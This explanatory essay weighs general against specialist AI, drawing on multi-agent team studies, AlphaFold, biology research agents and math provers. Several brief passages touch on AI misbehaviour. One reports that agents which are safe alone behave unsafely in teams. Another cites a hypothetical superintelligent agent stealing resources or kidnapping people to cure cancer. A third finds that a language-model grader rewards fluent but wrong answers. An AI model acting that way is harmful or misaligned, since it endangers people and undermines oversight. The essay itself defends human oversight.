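In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think the field is pursuing the wrong goal. They argue that people think their own intelligence is general only because they can't see all the things they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but an ordinary chess program beats him easily, so even his chess is good only by human standards.

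Like Hassabis, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem. They add that a system with finite energy will do better on a few tasks than one that spreads the same energy over many. Training on several tasks together can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes the model worse at another because the tasks compete for the same capacity. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold. They doubt that an AI trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would predict the structures as well as a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts of its own.

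The theorem gives less support than it seems to, because it averages over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, but the tasks people pay for have a lot in common. Translation, summarising and question answering all depend on grammar and on facts about the world, and a model that learns these for one task can use them for the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help. Proteins and laundry share little structure, so using them as the example favours the argument.

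In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) are more concerned with safety and control. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated it is inside. By that definition, a large company that sells one well-specified product is a specialist. They object that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised systems more heavily than general ones, and compare this to letting a family doctor operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist.

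They find the usual objections to specialisation weaker for machines. Narrow, repetitive work bores and harms people, but not software. Companies often bring their suppliers in-house because contracts are expensive to write and enforce, and software firms gain when their products work together. However, a company that combines everything can gain too much market power, and one break-in can expose all its customers.

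The objection they find most compelling is Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of p quantities, x₁ to xₚ, and the noise has the same known variance σ² in each. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But if p is at least 3, a better rule is to multiply every measurement by

1 − (p − 2) × σ² / (x₁² + … + xₚ²).

With ten measurements, each with a variance of 1, and squares that add up to 40, the factor is 0.8, so every estimate shrinks by a fifth. Estimating the quantities together in this way gives a lower expected total squared error than estimating each one separately, even if they are as unrelated as rainfall and bus fares.

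El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result ignores how much computing is needed, and that pooled data makes it easier to identify individuals or to slip in malicious examples. Another limit is that the rule improves the total but can make any one estimate worse. A company selling one model to everybody cares about the total, but a customer with a single task cares only about that task and may still prefer a specialist.

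The main reply to both papers is that a generalist doesn't have to do everything with its own network. A language model that plays poor chess can pass the position to a chess engine and play the engine's move. A coordinating model that makes the same kind of call millions of times could also train a small specialist model to take over, at a profit if costs are anything like the $50,000 in the illustration. Goldfeder and colleagues don't really oppose this, since they recommend combining specialists into larger systems when a problem needs several. Their goal is a system that learns any useful task quickly, which would be a generalist system as defined above. Their case against merging everything into one network is much stronger than their case against using a general model as a coordinator.

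### Teams with the same budget

The case for a coordinating model depends partly on how much performance is lost by dividing the work. Since about 2023, many researchers have built teams of language-model agents that divide a task, debate an answer or check each other's work. In most of these experiments, the agents are all copies of one general model with different instructions or tools, so the results are better evidence about dividing work than about combining systems with truly different abilities.

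Many early reports of success compared the team with one answer from a single model. A team of five agents that talk for three rounds makes about 15 calls, so it uses perhaps 15 times as much computing as the single answer. A fairer comparison is with one model that answers the question many times, with the final answer chosen by majority vote.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies. Where he could compare teams with both a single quick answer and a single model voting among several of its own answers, teams beat the quick answer 123 times, but 53 of those leads disappeared against the voting model. Over 474 comparisons with a voting or budget-matched single model, teams failed to come out ahead in 74 percent and scored 4.2 points lower on average. He didn't choose the studies at random, and six of the nine were sceptical audits, so the percentages don't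 describe the whole field.

One of the nine gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning...*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem about information. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

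where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single agent could always write the same messages to itself and then follow the team's method, so at its best it can't do worse. The proof assumes that the agent makes perfect use of everything in front of it, and real models get worse at finding what matters as their input grows longer.

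Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the pieces of words a model produces while it reasons. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for any of the systems to reason usefully. Tran and Kiela warn that Google's Gemini models didn't reliably keep to their budgets, which could make teams look better than they were.

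*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on 134 household chores in a simulated world. All three team members used the same small model and could improve their instructions by trial and error. The team completed 76.9 percent of the tasks and a single improved agent completed 75.4 percent, a difference of two tasks, but the team made 1.8 times as many calls. By the end of the process, the planner's and critic's instructions were blank.

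Extra agents can still notice things that one agent misses. In the financial review task of *The More the Better?* (2026), with two of the four models, teams caught more of the masked defects than a single agent did, but with three of the four they raised more false alarms. A company that pays someone to check each alarm may lose much of the benefit to the added human work.

### When splitting the work pays

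*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful study for predicting when a team will help. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, and gave single agents and teams the same total number of working steps. On financial research, a single agent scored 34.9 percent on average and a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1 percent. On planning in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8 percent and the teams scored between 17.0 and 34.6 percent.

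The records of individual runs help explain the difference. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and finished in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every member could already see. In the financial task, by contrast, agents could search the news and the regulatory filings at the same time.

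Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, each improvement in the general model will make a team of its copies no longer worthwhile for some jobs, though it may also open up harder jobs where a team helps. Their formula explains only 37 percent of the variation in scores, but it picked the best structure for 87 percent of the combinations they held back to test it.

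Length is another reason to divide a task. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a job as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A single agent carries a growing record of everything it has done, which makes each new step more likely to fail. A fresh agent starts with a short summary, but the summary may leave something out. The chance of finishing without an error is

e^−(total loss from the steps + h × number of handovers),

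where h is the loss at each handover. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume that a fresh agent fails on about 1 percent of transactions, and that a single agent's failure rate climbs to 5 percent by the 22nd transaction and 19 percent by the 100th. They set h at 0.02, so each handover costs about 2 percent of the chance of success.

With those assumptions and a handover every five transactions, the team has a 71 percent chance of getting 20 transactions right, compared with 57 percent for the single agent. For 100 transactions, the team's chance is 16 percent and the single agent's is about 1 in 50,000.

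Anchan and Sen then measured the two kinds of loss for a real model on a ledger task and predicted that splitting would do better on tasks longer than about 10 steps. It did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of their predictions. They tested only one model on one task, with no runs shorter than 20 steps, so they haven't shown where the advantage begins.

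They also describe a consistent result by Jwalapuram and colleagues. Six automatically designed team systems usually lost to simple voting, but on one task that involved a lot of reading, a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. It evidently matters who divides the work. Ngo doubted that people could find the best internal structure for a general system, but an expert can sometimes find it for a bounded task.

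### When no agent has all the evidence

In most of these tests, one agent could have read everything. Specialists often can't do that, because each has its own data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated this with a hidden profile, a type of puzzle psychologists invented in the 1980s to study committees. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw the same four pieces of evidence, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further pieces, which favoured the right one.

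A single copy of the model that read all the evidence chose correctly 92.5 percent of the time. The five agents used about 30 times as many tokens to discuss the question and chose correctly 18.2 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in only 6 percent of cases. This result measures the kind of loss that worried Atreides, though in small language models instead of people. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024, and stronger models might share their evidence better. A coordinating model could avoid some of the problem by reading the specialists' evidence directly.

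Dividing a task among agents can also leave none of them responsible for the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines cases where agents that behave safely alone behave differently in a team. Each agent keeps to its own role, so none looks after the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the system's safety and have a central coordinator write down the safety requirements, both of which require considering the system as a whole.

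### An economy of agents

A market might coordinate agents without anyone seeing the whole task, as Hayek thought prices could in an economy. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (June 2026) built such a market from language-model agents. Each agent has an activation condition, instructions, a fixed bid and some money. At every step, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its action earns.

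Suppose agent A bids 3, wins and finds a company's annual report. Agent B then bids 5, wins, and uses the report to answer the question, which earns a reward of 10. B pays its bid to A, so B makes 5. A paid its own bid to the house, since nobody acted before it, so A makes 2. A made money without answering the question because B was willing to pay to take over the job once the report had been found.

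Between tasks, each agent pays rent. Agents whose wealth falls below zero are removed and replaced. Some of the new agents are variations on the richest agents, and others are corrected versions of the bankrupt ones. Each new agent bids slightly more than its first competitors, so it is guaranteed at least one chance to act.

Qi and colleagues tried this on Finance-Agent-Bench, a set of questions about company filings that agents answer with four tools. Each specialist could use only one tool. The population of specialists scored 45.0 percent at the start and 60.0 percent after 30 training tasks. A single agent with all four tools scored 45.0, and a debating team scored 50.0. In a separate set of runs, the full market averaged 52.5 with a best run of 65.0, and removing the auction lowered the average to 48.0.

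They also put a generalist with all four tools into the market to see whether it would drive out the specialists. The number of generalists rose briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks, then fell back to one, while the two most successful kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. Qi and colleagues suggest that the specialists developed precise instructions for a narrow job, whereas the generalist's instructions became long and vague.

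There are several reasons for caution. Every team structure that Kim and colleagues tried did well on this kind of task, financial research, so it is a favourable test for specialists. The market learned from 30 tasks, while the single agent that scored 45.0 learned from none. A rival system that did improve itself scored 50.0, only slightly below the market's average. It is also unclear from the main comparisons whether the two sides had equal computing. On a set of mathematics problems, the market's headline score of 57.0 beat the single agent's 51.9, but that was the market's best run, and its average was 43.9.

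The specialists and the generalist were also the same underlying model with different prompts and tools. The experiment therefore shows that narrow instructions can outcompete broad ones for control of a step, but every specialist still depended on a general model to read the filings and understand the question. A harder test would give the generalist a larger model than the specialists have and charge both sides the actual cost of their calls.

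## Biology: structure prediction and research agents

Qi and colleagues made their specialist systems by giving a general model narrower instructions. Biology has specialist systems that nobody could make that way. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. Researchers have used its second version for five years, long enough to start measuring what it has changed and what work it leaves to others.

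### What AlphaFold provides

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Given the order of the amino acids, AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would often spoil the fit unless the other changed too. Its neural network combines these patterns with what it learned from known structures to predict the atoms' coordinates.

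AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances to nearby amino acids would match an experiment. Suppose an amino acid has 20 neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The prediction gets 12 of the distances right to within 0.5 ångströms, 16 to within 1, 18 to within 2 and all 20 to within 4. Those shares are 60, 80, 90 and 100 percent, and their average is 82.5. AlphaFold has no experimental structure to compare with, so it learned to predict this average. DeepMind treats scores above 90 as very high and below 50 as very low. Very low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

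A separate score, the predicted aligned error, estimates how far out of place one part of the protein would be if another part were lined up correctly. Two halves of a protein can each score 95 while the error between them is large. Each half is then probably right, but the predicted angle between them means very little. A chemist or coordinating model that reads only the first score would miss this.

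Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and found substantial errors in roughly a tenth of even the most confident ones. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

Even a perfectly accurate protein structure leaves most of a drug developer's questions unanswered. Proteins with similar shapes can do different jobs, so a structure may suggest a protein's function but rarely establishes it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how a protein fits together with DNA or a small molecule, but this doesn't establish how tightly the molecule binds. A molecule that binds well may also bind to a dozen other proteins, or the liver may turn it into something poisonous. Somebody then has to decide whether to run a trial, which patients to include, and whether the likely benefit justifies the risk and cost. Answering these questions takes knowledge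 of chemistry, toxicology, medicine and finance.

### What changed after 2021

In July 2021, researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which laboratories determined structures by experiment hardly changed afterward. The predictions could have led laboratories to stop doing this slow, expensive work, or given them a head start that helped them do it faster.

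Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a group that studies how to support innovation, analysed 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. It linked AlphaFold 2 directly or indirectly to 550,000 publications by almost 2 million researchers. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the study suggests that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. Google DeepMind supported the study, financially or otherwise, but Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods.

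The two findings can both be true. If novel structures make up a fifth of what a laboratory submits, 40 percent more of them raises its total by only 8 percent, and the laboratory may drop some routine work to make room. The laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may also have been more ambitious to begin with. A count of experimental structures also captures little of the benefit to biologists who would never have determined a structure themselves and can now look up a predicted one in a minute, without doing the experiment.

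AlphaFold 2's measured effect on medicine depends heavily on what it is compared with. Google DeepMind reports that research linked to AlphaFold 2 is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles as typical work in structural biology. But a new method that attracted many strong laboratories would be expected to be cited more than typical work. Innovation Growth Lab also made a fairer comparison, with other frontier developments in the field, and describes the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as "moderate and mixed".

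John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, estimates that it has made structural biology about 5 to 10 percent more efficient, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science. If structural biology took up a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, a 10 percent efficiency gain there would shorten the whole process by less than 1 percent.

Testing in people is the slow part of developing a drug, and a faster design tool can't do much to shorten the time it takes to recruit patients and see whether they get better. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, took about 18 months to get from a target for a lung disease to a drug candidate, rentosertib. Human testing began in late 2021. Results from 71 patients who took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks were published in 2025, and the company still needs larger trials before it can sell the drug.

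A general system that combines specialist models could reduce the number of drug trials that fail. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market, mostly because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. If choosing candidates better raised the success rate from 10 to 15 percent, a company would need fewer than seven candidates for each approved drug instead of ten, which would save far more than predicting structures faster. But choosing better means combining the structure with genetics, toxicology and evidence about which patients are likely to respond. AlphaFold has kept its value for five years without doing any of that, and its success means companies lose more by not having a good system to combine its results with the other evidence.

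### A general model with specialist tools

Several companies now sell systems meant to fill the gap. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report published by Scripps News, lists Anthropic's Claude Science, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, Microsoft's Quine and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. These work like large language models but also draw on scientific datasets such as DNA sequences.

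Such a system usually starts by splitting a question into smaller ones. For example, it might split "Which existing drug might slow this disease?" into questions about what goes wrong in the cells, which laboratory test would show an improvement, and which drugs act on the faulty process. The coordinating model sends searches to a literature tool, sequences to a structure predictor, and data to a program that it often writes itself. It then compares the candidate answers and proposes an experiment.

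Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues (2025) described a small, clear example in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*. Nanobodies are small fragments of antibodies, and the aim was to alter four existing ones so that they would bind to newer variants of the coronavirus. A general model, GPT-4o, played a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic. In their meetings, these agents chose three specialist tools. ESM estimates how natural a mutated protein sequence looks, a version of AlphaFold predicts how the nanobody and the virus protein fit together, and Rosetta estimates the binding energy. The agents combined the results into one score:

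score = 0.2 × (ESM's rating) + 0.5 × (AlphaFold's confidence where the proteins meet) − 0.3 × (Rosetta's energy)

The energy has a minus sign because lower energy means tighter binding. Human scientists then made and tested 92 of the designs, and two showed promising binding to newer variants.

This is a clear case of coordination, since the project needed both a general model to plan it and a specialist model to predict the structures. But once the agents had written the formula for combining the results, a spreadsheet could apply it. The agents chose the weights by judgement, and they had to use AlphaFold's confidence in the shape as a proxy for binding strength, which that confidence doesn't measure. A general model may therefore be needed to set up a new kind of integration but much less needed to repeat it.

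Other systems leave the comparison of hypotheses to a language model. Google's co-scientist holds a tournament in which the model debates hypotheses in pairs and picks winners, and it rates them with the Elo scale used in chess. A hypothesis with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time. In chess, the board decides who won. In the co-scientist's tournament, a language model decides, so a high rating shows that a hypothesis persuades the judge. Whether it is also true has to come from an experiment.

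### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, which the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse presented in 2025, went from a question to a result in cells and then to a new question. It coordinates three agents. Crow and Falcon search and summarise scientific papers, with Falcon writing the longer reports, and Finch analyses experimental data.

The researchers asked Robin to work on the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The disease damages a layer of cells at the back of the eye. Among other things, this layer swallows debris from the light-sensing cells. Based on the literature, Robin proposed finding a drug that would make the layer swallow debris faster.

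| Step | What the AI system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Question | | Chose the disease |
| Strategy | Searched papers, compared possible mechanisms, proposed a cell test | |
| First drugs | Wrote reports on candidates and ranked them in pairs | Obtained and tested ten |
| First results | Analysed the measurements and picked out Y-27632, a laboratory compound | Wrote the prompts that kept the analysis reliable |
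| Mechanism | Proposed measuring gene activity, then analysed the data | Treated the cells and ran the measurement |
| Second drugs | Used the first results to propose new candidates | Tested them |
| Outcome | Identified ripasudil as the best performer | Decided what to claim and wrote it up |

Ripasudil was already used in Japan as eye drops for glaucoma, so doctors know something about its safety in the eye. The gene measurement also suggested another possible target, a protein that pumps fats out of cells. FutureHouse says the project took two and a half months from first idea to submitted paper.

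The result shows that ripasudil made cells in a dish clear more debris, which may or may not slow vision loss in people. Other researchers had already linked the enzymes the drug blocks to macular degeneration, so the idea was not entirely new.

Robin is still fairly good evidence about integration. It combined the literature on a disease, the literature on drugs and new laboratory data, and its second list of drugs was better as a result. People supplied the goal, did the physical work, wrote detailed protocols from Robin's outlines and helped the weakest agent, but judging what the combined evidence meant was not their main role. The laboratory work seems the hardest of these steps to automate. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that biology needs a robot able to do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost instinctively, and that robotics isn't close.

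### How often the conclusions are right

Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, released a more ambitious system called Kosmos in November 2025. A person provides a dataset and a research goal. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and reading papers. It keeps a shared record so that each of its agents can build on what the others have found. In a typical run, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code.

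Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4 percent accurate. The breakdown is more informative than the total:

- Statements from data analysis: 85.5 percent accurate
- Statements from the literature: 82.1 percent accurate
- Statements that interpreted or combined findings: 57.9 percent accurate

So Kosmos was weakest at the job a generalist system is supposed to do. If a conclusion needs one statement of each type and the errors are independent, all three statements would be right about 41 percent of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and three reports are a small sample, but the ordering makes sense. A reader can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, whereas an interpretation can be wrong even when the findings it rests on are correct.

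The time Kosmos saves depends on how long its interpretations take to check. Scientists who worked with it estimated that one run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. But if two in five of its interpretations are wrong, somebody has to find out which ones, and Edison warned that Kosmos often pursues statistically significant findings of no scientific interest. A person who can reject a bad interpretation in an afternoon still saves a lot of time, but if rejecting it takes a six-month experiment, most of the saving may be lost.

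Kosmos came out almost a year ago, and newer general models would probably score higher. But there is no reason to think they would improve only at interpretation, so the gap between the three figures may remain even as the figures rise.

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 alone with ChemCrow, a system that gives GPT-4 eighteen chemistry tools, including ones for planning a synthesis and checking a molecule's safety. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow, especially on harder tasks. GPT-4 alone did well mainly where it had memorized the answer, such as how to make a common compound.

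They also had a language model grade the same answers, and it graded GPT-4 higher without the tools. It apparently rewarded fluent, complete-looking answers and missed the errors in the chemistry. The grader was a 2023 model, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about any system that uses a language model to rank its own hypotheses.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford, on eight research tasks. They reported that it scored about five times as high as the language model alone, but only 43 percent higher than a similar model that could write and run code. Much of the benefit therefore came from ordinary programming, and a smaller but still useful part came from Biomni's specialist tools and databases. These tasks may not show the full value of specialist systems, because a model can quickly write a program to analyse a table of gene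 activity, but not one that does what AlphaFold does.

These comparisons include the general model in every condition, so they don't show how much it adds to the tools. A fair test would compare the general model's plans with an expert's fixed sequence of the same tools, on the same budget, and count how often the model's plan led to a better experiment. The nanobody project would suit this test well, because researchers could replace the agents' weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with equal weights, make the designs that each formula ranked highest, and count how many from each set bound.

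### Who put the enzyme system together?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a researcher in Copenhagen said that his group had already found the same system and he had been discussing it with Claude.

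The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats resembling those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that researchers had previously identified the enzyme in a very large virus, and that the claimed discovery was the arrangement around it.

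*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. In each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, without human input, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

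An agent made the discovery on a tangent, while reading the raw DNA next to an odd-looking enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Programs that look for CRISPR-like repeats have existed for years, so a specialist system might have found the pattern if someone had run it on the right stretch of DNA. The agent contributed by looking there and recognising that the repeats, the unusual enzyme and the gap in the literature were significant together.

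Anthropic's scientists then found in laboratory tests that the virus's host produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the row. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. The New York Times report that made his account widely known ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, The Insider's Russian summary of that report, Mestre says he first found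 the enzymes in 2022. He says his group identified the RNAs more than a year ago by analysing data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says its AI found. He had worked with Anthropic's models for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of manuscripts about the enzymes.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its molecular biologists can't access those conversations. Mestre told CNN he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks information about it may have reached the model in training, but he finds it more likely that the search depended on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

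What the case says about general integrators depends on which account is right.

If the agents worked from public data and a one-line brief, they did the integration themselves. Mestre's earlier discovery of the pattern would then hardly matter to the question, because rediscovering an unpublished result is as hard as discovering it. It might even strengthen the evidence, since an independent group would have confirmed that the pattern was worth finding.

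If Mestre's drafts somehow influenced the model, he and his colleagues had already put the parts together, and the agents reproduced a known answer. Nobody has produced evidence that the drafts influenced the model.

Mestre prefers an explanation in which Anthropic's own scientists deserve part of the credit. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background know that reverse transcriptases are a promising place to look, and they would recognise a good report among 19. Choosing where to look is part of making a discovery, but Anthropic's announcement leaves unclear how much that choice contributed here. It describes a way of working in which agents collaborate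 with humans "in every step", and soon afterwards says that Claude discovered the system "autonomously".

Anthropic could do much to resolve this by publishing the full brief and the agents' records, and by letting outsiders repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. Repeating the search several times would also show whether the agents find ART regularly or found it by luck while following one side path.

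A similar argument followed an early test of Google's co-scientist. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of viral DNA come to be in many species of bacteria, and within two days it gave the answer his team had reached after years of work but had not yet published. It later emerged that the material given to the system included an earlier paper of his with an important part of the answer. Penadés told New Scientist that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and the system had put them together. That is a smaller achievement than having the idea from nothing, but it is still a contribution, of the same kind Don Swanson made when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome.

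The dispute may also affect which models scientists use and what data they share. Finkelstein thinks many scientists will hesitate to give these tools unpublished results, and Mestre is winding up his projects with Claude and moving to other models. A coordinating model can only combine the data it is given. If laboratories keep their best data to themselves, a less capable model that runs on their own computers may be better at combining specialist work.

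### Drexler's forecast for biomedical research

In section 28 of his report, Drexler discussed a standard worry that a superintelligent AGI agent told only to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replied that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money, reviewing competing proposals, treating patients and regulating all this work. He expected diverse AI systems to automate and coordinate these tasks, and found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research, or even all of cancer research, as a single task for a generic system to learn.

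Seven years later, much of this looks right. Robin has separate agents for reading and for analysis, the nanobody project relied on three specialist programs, and no one has asked a system to take on the whole problem of a disease. Even Anthropic's agents had a bounded task that ended with a set of reports.

But the systems are less diverse than Drexler expected. The immunologist, the critic and the principal investigator in the nanobody project were all GPT-4o, and in Anthropic's search the planner and the reviewer were both Claude. Drexler preferred many systems partly because they could check each other. A reviewer that is the same model as the planner is likely to miss some of the same errors, and the ChemCrow result suggests that these can include errors in chemistry. Only the specialist programs are truly separate, and they mostly run queries that the general model chooses.

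He was firmest that investment decisions, experiments on living subjects and clinical use need strong human oversight. He wrote that this oversight "is not optional (it is part of the task)", since it is usually required by law and institutional rules as well as by ethics. He expected AI to help by describing what a research plan would mean for people and predicting which parts would concern them, so that they could focus their limited attention on those parts.

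Nothing in these cases contradicts Drexler's view that oversight is part of the task, but most of them stop before the stage he was writing about, which begins when a drug goes into an animal or a patient. Reading 1,500 papers and choosing which 19 reports were worth a scientist's time didn't require an ethics committee's approval. People took part in Robin's work because the agents couldn't pipette and sometimes analysed data badly, and in Anthropic's because somebody had to judge whether the find was interesting. The need for people in those steps depends on what AI systems and robots can do and what they cost, so companies will remove people from them when they can. The oversight Drexler described would remain even if a general system did all of the combining before that stage, and so would the years of waiting to see whether patients recover.

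## Mathematics: general models and mechanical proof checkers

Mathematicians can test their results faster than medical researchers, who must wait for patients to respond to a medicine. Once somebody has written a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step mechanically. The checker that AI developers use most is Lean. In 2024 the best AI systems for hard proofs were specialists built around Lean. General language models have since overtaken them and now write proofs for Lean to check.

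### How AlphaProof searched

A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. Suppose the goal is to show that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. One tactic uses the assumption to get whole numbers k and m, with a = 2k and b = 2m. The next supplies k + m as half of the sum. That leaves 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which a tactic for routine algebra proves. After each tactic, Lean either shows what remains to be proved or reports an error.

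Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treated theorem proving as a game, using methods from AlphaZero, the laboratory's program for chess and Go. Given the remaining goals, a neural network generated possible tactics and estimated how much work was left. A tree search then tried these tactics, concentrating on the promising branches. When a branch ended in a complete proof, the network learned to favour the tactics that had led there.

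People had written too few Lean proofs to train on, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into many millions of Lean statements. Even an inaccurate translation was useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on those before returning to the original.

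At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three problems and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Their combined score was 28 points out of 42, which earns a silver medal and is one point short of gold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand for the systems, and some of the proofs took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

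### Gold in ordinary language

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model worked within the contest's time limits, used no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. An OpenAI researcher said this general-purpose model had received "very little IMO-specific work". Google DeepMind soon announced that it had also solved five problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

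The problems change every year, so the scores of 28 and 35 points aren't strictly comparable. But the general model did better under harder conditions, and nobody had to translate the problems for it.

When OpenAI moved away from Lean, it also gave up automatic checking, so former medallists had to grade the answers. Grading by hand is easy for six school problems but much harder for research. In February 2026 OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions the setters had kept private. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company wrote that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In a later round with ten new problems, the competing AI systems between them got six or seven essentially right, but Scientific American reported that people had to sift those answers from a great deal of garbage.

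### A coordinator without AlphaProof

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had to act as the "manual connective tissue" between chatbots, formal provers and computer scripts. The system it describes, built at Google DeepMind, is meant to take over that job.

A mathematician and a project coordinator agent first agree on a question and a list of goals. The project coordinator opens a workstream for each goal. Every workstream has its own coordinator, which can create sub-agents to search the literature, write programs or attempt proofs. The workstreams share a file system, so one can run a program that another has written. A workstream can finish only when every AI reviewer has approved its report. If a workstream gets stuck, the project coordinator asks the mathematician for help.

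The sub-agents all run on standard Gemini models and write informal proofs. The laboratory that built AlphaProof, a specialist system for proofs, made a working research system without it. Zheng and colleagues suggest adding AlphaProof later, to give more confidence in results that existing formal libraries can express.

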